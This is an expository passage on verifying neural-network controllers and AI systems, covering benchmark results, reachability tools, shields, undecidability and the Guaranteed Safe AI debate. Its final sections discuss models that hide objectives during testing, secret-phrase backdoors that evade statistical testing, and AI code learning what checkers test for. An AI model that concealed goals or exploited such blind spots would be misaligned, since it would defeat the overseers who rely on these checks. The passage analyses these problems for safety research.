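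These counts can miss false proofs, because a false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's proposers had removed queries with counterexamples that a standard search could find, and they warn that the remaining queries may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, so its perfect score on the transformers is weak evidence. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as the hardware competition already does.

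### From one decision to a whole run

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. It has 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs that describe the encounter and scores five possible pieces of advice. When researchers first checked the system's ten requirements, in 2017, a query could take days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. But a proof that the advice is acceptable in each situation doesn't show that the aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how the pilot and the aircraft respond over many seconds.

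To check that, a tool has to follow the loop of network and environment over time and keep track of how the network's output depends on the state. Suppose a controller keeps a quantity x near 0 by adding u = −x at each step, so that the true value is 0 after one step. If x starts between −1 and 1 and the tool records only that u lies in the same range, it computes a new range for x of −2 to 2. The range doubles at every step and after ten steps runs from −1,024 to 1,024. Tools avoid this by expressing both the state and the action in terms of the same starting values, for example with the zonotopes described earlier.

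*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 tasks. One task uses VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine small networks, one for each piece of advice it may have given a second earlier. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another aircraft and is descending. The mandate is that the two aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart in height at each of the next ten one-second steps.

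The pilot can respond to most advice with one of several accelerations. The tools didn't cover every sequence of choices, so their developers fixed the pilot's behaviour in advance, either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together:

| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | proved | proved |
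| 22.5 feet per second | proved | violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | violated | violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | violated | violated |

Neither column covers a pilot who mixes the two. Always choosing the acceleration that is worst at the moment doesn't necessarily give the worst outcome, because that acceleration may trigger stronger advice a second later. The violations are less alarming than they look, because the aircraft are at least 15 seconds away from meeting horizontally during those ten seconds.

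The other tasks control things like cars, pendulums and a small drone. None of their networks has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, far fewer than the largest networks in VNN-COMP. The table gives the time three of the tools took to prove that the controller meets its requirement:

| Task | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 seconds | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
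| Robot avoiding an obstacle, 6 seconds | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Drone reaching a height, 5 seconds | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |

CROWN-Reach verified the drone task by dividing the set of starting states into 1,024 parts and checking each one. JuliaReach could verify it only after its developers narrowed the starting ranges to a hundredth of their original width.

Long runs with frequent decisions are harder to verify. One controller balances a pole on a cart and makes 50 decisions a second, or 500 in a ten-second run. CORA proved that this controller met its requirement only when each starting range was cut to 40 percent of its width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original set of starting states. In a 40-second spacecraft docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states CORA computed grew too large to prove anything. No tool has solved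 that task for the full set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the task's speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

How often a controller makes decisions can also change whether it passes the check. Three tools proved that a neural network controller brings a pendulum into the required range when it makes a new decision every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can model only a controller that reacts continuously, and in that model the same network fails to meet the requirement.

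### A car controller and a proof for unlimited time

An invariant can remove the time limit. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) study a car that follows another in a single lane. The car behind is at position x with speed v, and the car in front is at x′ with speed v′. Each has length L. The rear car can always brake with a deceleration of at least b, and the front car brakes with at most B. The rear car can still avoid a crash if

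x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B)

This means that if both cars brake until they stop, the rear one stops without hitting the front one. For example, suppose both drive at 30 metres per second, b is 3 and B is 5. The rear car needs 150 metres to stop and the front car needs 90, so their positions must be more than 60 metres plus a car's length apart.

With the theorem prover KeYmaera X, Prebet and colleagues proved that this condition holds forever if the controller brakes whenever any other action could violate it before the next decision. The proof covers trips of any length and reaction times that vary up to a fixed limit. Although the proof doesn't involve a neural network, it makes it possible to check a network one decision at a time instead of over whole trips. A network is safe if its action in every state that meets the condition is one that the proof allows. The condition contains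 squared speeds, which most network checkers can't handle, so the researchers used their own tool, NCubeV.

The researchers trained a network to choose between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating, and it failed the check. NCubeV took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of states in which the network chooses an action the proof doesn't allow. The researchers then ran simulations starting from one state in each region. The car crashed from 538 of these states in ordinary simulated traffic, and from 3,593 when the front car braked hard. Simulated drivers seldom brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn that the front car might do so.

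They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where the front car had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car, but it also failed the check, with 11,059 unsafe regions. Runs from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car.

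The check also exposed a fault in the simulator. In some runs the car crashed even though it braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. The simulator moved the cars in large time steps, and these crashes disappeared with smaller steps. Almost all the crashes caused by the network's choices remained.

### Making learned agents easier to check

Designers can also change the agent to make it easier to check, for example by *distillation* into a decision tree. They run the trained network in many states, record its choices, and fit a tree of if-then questions to them. For the tank's network, the tree needs only one question, whether the level is below 5. The tree is an ordinary set of rules, so designers can check it with the methods for rule-based agents.

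Distilling a network into a decision tree either loses precision or produces a large tree. Suppose a network brakes when the distance in metres is less than twice the speed, for speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second. A tree that compares one quantity with a constant at each branch can only approximate that sloping boundary with steps. With four equal speed bands, a tree that never brakes too late will brake up to 20 metres too early. Eight bands halve the error but double the number of rules, and with ten inputs instead of two, the number of rules can become unmanageable.

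A proof about the tree covers the network only if the two agree closely enough. The designer can run the tree instead of the network, or prove a bound on the difference. One VNN-COMP benchmark checks such bounds for a linear approximation of an aircraft's steering network. If the network's output for input x always lies between Ax + b + l and Ax + b + u, a proof about the linear formula with an added error between l and u also covers the network. Nine tools answered all 60 queries about these bounds. They proved the bound in 59 and found a violation in the other, so that part of the approximation needs a wider error range.

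Another approach is to train the network so that tools can bound it more easily. The obstacle-avoiding robot has a second controller of the same size, trained on whole sets of states instead of single ones. CORA took 2.3 seconds on this controller, compared with 412 on the first, and CROWN-Reach took 22 seconds, compared with 135. JuliaReach and immrax produced proofs only for the second controller.

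Such training can make image classifiers less accurate. Kaulen, a VNN-COMP organizer, trained networks on small photos in ten categories so that tools could prove their labels stable under slight changes to every pixel. With the larger of two permitted changes, a network labelled 57 percent of test photos correctly, and αβ-CROWN could prove 35 percent both correct and stable. With the smaller change, the figures were 84 and 66 percent. Ordinarily trained networks label well over 90 percent of these photos correctly, but without any proof of stability. Widening the network trained for the smaller change raised its accuracy by about two points but lowered the proved share to 60 percent, because more checks ran out of time.

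### Repairing a controller after a failed check

Retraining changes the network everywhere and can introduce new faults. It also doesn't guarantee that the next check will succeed, as the second car controller showed. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the controller only where a failed check shows it must change.

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, needs a controller that divides the possible states into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each. A repair can then replace the action in one cell without changing the others. They use a kind of learned controller that is exactly equivalent to a circuit of small lookup tables. It can learn from examples much as an ordinary network does, and they cite earlier work in which such controllers did about as well as conventional ones on difficult control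 tasks.

The difficulty is that the fatal action may come long before the violation. A car approaching an obstacle may already be going too fast for braking to help. ReachECO therefore searches backward for a point where a different action still works:

1. Compute the reachable states step by step until some of them lead into the unsafe region.
2. For those states, look for another action that is safe for one step.
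3. If there is none, go back one step and look for actions that are safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
4. Check that all the changes fit together, since two repairs may require different actions in the same cell.
5. Patch the controller and resume the reachability analysis from the earliest step the changes affect.

If the search gets back to the starting states without finding a safe alternative, the method returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues proved that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model. If the procedure tries every available action, it also finds a repair whenever one exists within the precision of the reachability analysis. They report successful repairs on cruise control, spacecraft docking and car-driving tasks. The method doesn't apply directly to an ordinary network, which has no separate cells to patch.

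### Rules that override the network

A *shield* leaves the network as it is and checks each action before the agent carries it out. For the tank, the shield could be a single rule that closes the valve at every reading of 6 or more and otherwise allows the network's action. The checker then models the network as able to take any action below level 6. If this model passes, the tank can't overflow whichever network the agent uses, even if the network is later retrained.

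Prebet and colleagues turned the conditions from their car proof into two such safeguards. One replaces any forbidden action with braking, and the other picks the action that the network rates highest among those the proof allows. They tried both on their first network, which crashed in 99.6 percent of 1,000 runs behind a car that braked hard. With either safeguard it never crashed, and its average driving score rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The racing cars described earlier did worse with a similar arrangement, but nobody had verified their fallback controller.

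The shield needs a safe action to fall back on and accurate values for the variables in its rules. Even the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the range that the model allows. These speeds would have disabled the second safeguard, which intervenes only in states that fit the model, so the researchers had to widen its limits. The tank's shield also wouldn't stop a network that never opens the valve.

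### Camera images

The forbidden states of an aircraft on a taxiway are easy to describe by position, for example more than 5 metres from the centre line. But if the controller steers by camera, the network's input is an image with thousands of pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show that the aircraft is that far from the line. The environment model would also have to specify every image the camera might take at each position, in any weather and light.

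Many image queries in VNN-COMP avoid this problem by starting from one photo and allowing tiny changes. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the changes correspond to camera movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner answered 99 of the benchmark's 100 queries, but its proofs do not cover a photo taken from the other side of the room.

The aircraft benchmark with the linear copy replaces the camera with a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and the controller together form a network with only four inputs, which tools can check easily. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may record a shadow or a parked vehicle that never appears in the generated images.

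*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the camera and its software report the true state plus an error of limited size, and so leaves images out of the analysis. The method assumes the worst permitted error at every moment and computes all the states from which some sequence of errors leads to failure. From every other state, the controller is safe up to the chosen time horizon. If the controller is a neural network, the method uses the bounding methods above to find the range of commands it might give.

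Lin and colleagues point out that one can always set the limit on e high enough to cover every error that occurs in use, though this makes the result more pessimistic. Someone still has to know how high that is and, as with the car brake, measurements can't rule out a larger error. If low sun can throw the estimate off by 20 metres on a narrow taxiway, a limit that covers this case will probably make every controller fail the check.

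### Large language models

The closest that VNN-COMP's main track comes to chatbots is a set of sentence classifiers meant to recognize when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, or asks for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The classifier has a single layer of 128 neurons. For each example sentence, the researchers generated variants with the same meaning, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and required the classifier to give every point in the box the same label.

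αβ-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found violations in the other 662. Neither result carries over cleanly to real sentences. A violating point may not correspond to any sentence, and another way of asking the same question may fall outside a box that passed. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers either.

Better tools might in time handle the many billions of parameters in a full-sized language model, but defining U is a harder problem. One could write a mandate that a model never outputs a particular sentence, but a paraphrase would do the same harm. Whether an answer is false, or helps someone commit a crime, depends on facts about the world and on what the reader does next. The car's shield works because two positions and two speeds are enough to tell whether an action is safe. No one has a comparable list of variables for a conversation, or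 a model of how a reader's beliefs change from one message to the next. Tools such as Agentproof and Soteria therefore check the workflow and the tool calls around a language model, where the states and steps are known.

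## What a passed check does not prove

When a sound check passes a set of rules, it proves that no run of the model reaches a forbidden state, but not that the model matches the world. If the agent can be any program with unlimited memory, no sound checker can pass every safe agent.

### No sound checker clears every safe program

Suppose the tank's owner replaces the three rules with an arbitrary program that has unlimited time and memory. A checker that cleared every safe program of this kind, and no unsafe one, would solve the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given computation ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every computation. The two problems are linked as follows:

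1. Choose any computation C.
2. Write a controller that keeps the valve closed while it carries out C. If C ends, the controller opens the valve and never closes it again.
3. If C ends, the tank overflows. If C never ends, the valve stays closed. The controller is therefore safe exactly when C never ends.
4. A checker that clears the controller has thus proved that C never ends. Running C proves that it ends, if it does. Someone who ran the checker and C side by side would always get an answer eventually, which Turing showed to be impossible.

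Turing's proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program D always correctly determines whether a computation ends. We could then write a program G that reads a program's text and uses D to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. G runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G is given its own text, it stops exactly when D outputs that it won't. D is therefore wrong about G, so no such D can exist.

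Even a short, readable program can pass every test run on it without being proved safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but Pérez-Acle lists the conjecture as unproved. The program passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

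### Prohibitions, secrets and answers

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and has to back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. What the gatekeeper can establish depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| the program never performs a forbidden action | yes | no |
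| its published output doesn't depend on a secret | no | no |
| it eventually answers every request | no | no |

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program breaks a prohibition by running it until it does. Leaks are harder to confirm. Suppose a program publishes "0" immediately if the secret is 0, but only after some computation C ends if the secret is 1. If C never ends, the second output stays empty, so the outputs differ and the program leaks. But an observer who has seen nothing so far can't tell whether the output is late or will never come. The observer in this model ignores timing, and one with a clock would see a difference whether or not C ends.

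A program with a duty to answer every request could handle request number n by running C for n steps. It answers if C is still running and gets stuck if C has ended. It answers every request if and only if C never ends, so no finite evidence can confirm compliance in every such case. Violations are equally hard to confirm for a program that answers only once C has ended.

Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record can settle it permanently, and recommends writing requirements in this form, such as "The program publishes a signed statement before it acts." But most safety mandates are prohibitions, and a program that publishes a signed statement can still let a tank overflow.

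### Time limits and random programs

A time limit makes checking possible, because a checker can run the program for the T steps that count and observe the result. However, Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before step T, the program has time to make the prediction wrong.

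Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated every step up to the limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation. A checker that is always faster than running the program must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. Sound over-approximating checkers give no answer for some safe programs.

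Programs written to defeat a checker are unusual, so Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent ever performed the forbidden action, and most of those did so early. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

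The secrecy test wrongly rejected some compliant programs, up to 0.37 percent of them, however long it ran. Each program that Pérez-Acle examined in detail published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was always ahead when the test stopped.

These figures probably make the obstacle look rarer than it is. Pérez-Acle left out the programs whose behaviour no method could determine, which are the ones most likely to cause trouble. Random instructions are also a poor guide to code from an AI system that might have learned what its checker tests for.

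### A weaker result from information theory

Another 2026 result concerns the *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs a string x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, represents each decision of an AI system as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy. Hasan proves that for any sound proof system and any sufficiently large n, the system can't prove a statement of the form

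x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n

If it could, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print x. The program's length would be a fixed number of bits plus roughly log n bits to specify n. For large n this is less than n, so K(x) would be less than n and the proved statement would be false.

A verifier can certify that a decision is compliant without proving anything about its complexity, K(x). Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a certain complexity therefore doesn't follow, because the argument depends only on the second half of the statement, which concerns K(x). For example, a log of a million tank levels that vary randomly between 0 and 8 is very complex, but a program can confirm that the tank obeyed its mandate by comparing each level with 8. Hasan's proposed remedy, attaching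 a proof of compliance to each decision, also requires such proofs to exist.

### What a finite rule set gives up

The halting argument doesn't apply to the tank's rules, because a search through 22 states always ends. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 deterministic models with three states and found 1,850 safe and 894 unsafe, with none undecided. For large finite models, the search may still take too long to finish.

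To keep the model finite, the designer has to limit everything the agent can remember and can't let it run arbitrary code with access to the valve. If the agent needs to run code, a shield can check every valve command, as it can for a neural network. The code can then be as complicated as the designer wants, but the shield will sometimes override a harmless request.

Gatekeepers already make similar trade-offs. Pérez-Acle's examples include the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe. It rejects some safe extensions, which developers then have to rewrite. Ethereum limits how much computation each transaction can use. A gatekeeper can reject some safe programs, as long as it admits the ones people need and no unsafe ones.

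Very simple lists of what to admit can reject many safe models. A list that admitted only models without any forbidden action accepted 71.9 percent of the safe three-state models and 47.3 percent of the safe five-state models.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A finite model can be checked completely and still be wrong about the world, as when the tank's sensor turned out to be slow. How much this matters is the main dispute over a proposal to apply such checks to much more capable AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of high-risk systems to provide three things:

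- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or other quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model.

These parts correspond closely to the environment model, the mandate and the checker. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, which a reachability check without probabilities can't provide.

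Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would give. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. At level 3, experts have examined every part of the model, and at level 4, someone has proved that the model follows from the laws of physics. At level 5, no world model is needed, because the system is safe in every possible world. People are too complex to model accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues would often describe a set of things people might do and require the system to be safe for all of them. The tank's model treats the inflow the same way.

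*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. Critics of the proposal start from the fact that proofs are about symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It could rule out certain faults in the code, but it couldn't prove that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way.

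Critics argue that nobody has a suitable model for many of the gravest threats. Whether a new DNA sequence would harm people depends on what it does inside a human body, perhaps over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one deliberately simple cell's life, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the body's initial state. Mapping about a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A buyer would also have to establish that the machine they received is the one described in the proof.

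### How good the replies are

Engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't need to verify whatever system they have. This is a good answer to the halting problem, and it's why the tank's rules are easy to check. It also helps with the machine the buyer receives, if its maker designs the hardware for inspection. But it doesn't help with the human body, which nobody designed to be verifiable.

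Supporters also point out that some useful guarantees require modeling much less of the world. To prove that a DNA synthesizer never makes a pathogen on a given list, an engineer has to model the machine and the list, but not the human body. This guarantee is narrower, because the machine can still make a pathogen that isn't on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues rightly argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. People can dispute a written limit on the tank's inflow, and can measure and monitor the inflow, but they may never notice an assumption hidden in a choice of tests.

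They also suggest reducing the guarantee to allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

that the real system complies. This shrinks quickly. With ε at one in a million and ten decisions a second, it falls to about 42 percent after a day. A strong guarantee over a long period therefore requires an extremely small ε, and someone has to justify that number with evidence from outside the proof.

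An attacker might find a plan that works even if the world is too unpredictable to model well enough for a proof of safety. The attacker needs only one such plan, while the proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. This is a problem for the further argument that AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that the world would then have to be predictable enough to model.

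People are the hardest part of the environment to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that lets a person do anything physically possible is one, and it is easy to write. But if the tank's environment model includes a visitor who may fill the tank with a hose, no valve rules can pass the check. To get a useful result, the engineer has to exclude some behaviour, and a real person might do what the engineer excluded.

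### The self-driving car as a test case

Supporters often use self-driving cars to show that a conditional proof can be worthwhile. They would start with a small verified operating system, which rules out whole classes of software faults. They would then measure how often the sensors fail. Finally, a verified program would check each action the neural network proposes against formal driving rules, such as *responsibility-sensitive safety*, which specifies safe distances and rights of way.

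The driving rules are designed to ensure that a car doesn't *cause* a crash, assuming that other road users behave in certain ways. This is a weaker mandate than "the car never crashes", because an oncoming driver can still swerve into the car, or a pedestrian can run out from behind a van. Some early summaries of the argument implied that only faulty sensors could lead to a crash, which critics rightly rejected.

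A passed check also depends on its physical assumptions. In the earlier car-following example from Prebet and colleagues, the rear car needed a gap of 60 metres plus a car's length. If worn tyres halve its braking, its stopping distance doubles to 300 metres and the 60 metres must increase to 210. The original proof is still valid, but a car that keeps the original gap can crash.

Critics also doubt that a filter strict enough to be proved safe can still let the car drive well. Prebet and colleagues found evidence that it can, since their shields prevented every crash and also improved the driving, but their simulation had only one lane and two cars. No comparable result exists for a busy street with children on it, where a proof would need far more assumptions.

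The car example therefore supports the claim that a proof can rule out some causes of accidents and show which assumptions remain. It gives little reason to expect a proof that an AI system will never harm anyone, because nobody has a usable model of all the ways it could cause harm.

### The research programmes in 2026

Dalrymple became the first director of a £59 million programme on these ideas at ARIA, a research funder backed by the British government. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas. This demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

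The programme has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialized AI because general models had improved so quickly that it expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that the programme moved £18 million from that work to verification tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

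ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The first round will run to completion. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. It still lists energy grids and clinical trials as possible applications.

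Agreement with the critics was not ARIA's reason for these changes. Still, the critics' arguments are weakest in cybersecurity, because much of an attacked program's environment is also software that engineers can describe exactly. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. In the revised plan, ARIA also accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

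Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the proposal, is pursuing a different guarantee. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical framework, from a team he leads, for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The safety argument relies on assumptions about how training shapes the system, so it too could fail if the real system doesn't match them.

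### What regulators can ask for

Regulators face the same problem when they decide what evidence to accept. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. By their reading, many of these call for evidence that an AI system has no hidden objectives or won't escape human control. Developers mostly offer behavioural test results.

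Behavioral tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and they can support a claim about bias or about robustness under specified conditions. But they can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence, and AI systems add a further difficulty because they may be able to recognize the test.

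Seth and Sankarapu would limit the weight that laws give to behavioural evidence and add evidence from inside the model. In one study they cite, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. Those classifiers were trained on examples of known deception, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't have. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that methods for examining a model's internals can't yet fully make up for the limits of behavioural evidence. They also distinguish what can be verified from what the law accepts, because a developer may be able to comply with a statute by submitting documents.

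Another option is to allow a small, stated probability of failure. Levy and Perl observe in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) that Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act require documentation of risk management and robustness but don't specify what form the evidence must take. None of the major frameworks they examined sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Aviation, by contrast, allows a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours.

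Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set the permitted failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer or an outside body would then test random samples from that range and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Testers wouldn't need access to the system's internals, and they could repeat the test after every update.

The amount of testing depends on δ. If n independent tests produce no failures, a tester can be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below δ when

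(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

To test the mandate that at most one refund in a thousand goes to the wrong account, 4,603 correct refunds in a row are enough. For a limit of one in a billion, the tester needs about 4.6 billion.

Levy and Perl's method is meant to avoid such numbers by measuring how close the system comes to a wrong answer in each test. If these measurements follow a bell curve, possibly after a transformation, the curve can be used to estimate the chance of failures too rare to observe. On small aircraft networks, the estimates came within 1 percent of exact results. That is encouraging for common failures but is very little evidence about a rate of one in a billion, which depends on the far end of the curve. For their main example, an emergency braking system with that limit, Levy and Perl describe the procedure but report no measured results.

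A statistical certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase, random samples will almost certainly not include that phrase.

Regulators can ask for proof that a system obeys some mandates. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council, calls formal proof the "gold standard" for establishing properties of software. It suggests prohibiting AI systems from, for example, copying themselves or breaking into computer systems, and says a prohibition should be clear enough to measure. It acknowledges that "no advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows.

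A regulator of rule-based agents can combine proof with statistics. The supplier would submit the rules, the forbidden states, the environment model and a certificate that the regulator can check with its own program. The supplier would also list every assumption behind the model and provide evidence for each one, as DO-333 already requires in aviation. If the proof shows that the rules are safe whenever assumptions A₁ to Aₖ hold, then

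P(violation) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₖ fails)

For the tank, the assumptions include that the sensor reading is up to date and that the inflow is at most 2. Suppose the supplier wants to show, with 99 percent confidence for each assumption, that it fails on fewer than one day in a thousand. With one tank, the supplier would need 4,603 days without a failure, or more than 12 years, but with a hundred identical tanks in similar conditions, 47 days would be enough. If these were the only assumptions, the chance of an overflow would then be below two in a thousand per day, with at least 98 percent confidence. The regulator would still have to ask whether any assumptions are missing from the list, because the calculation doesn't account for them.
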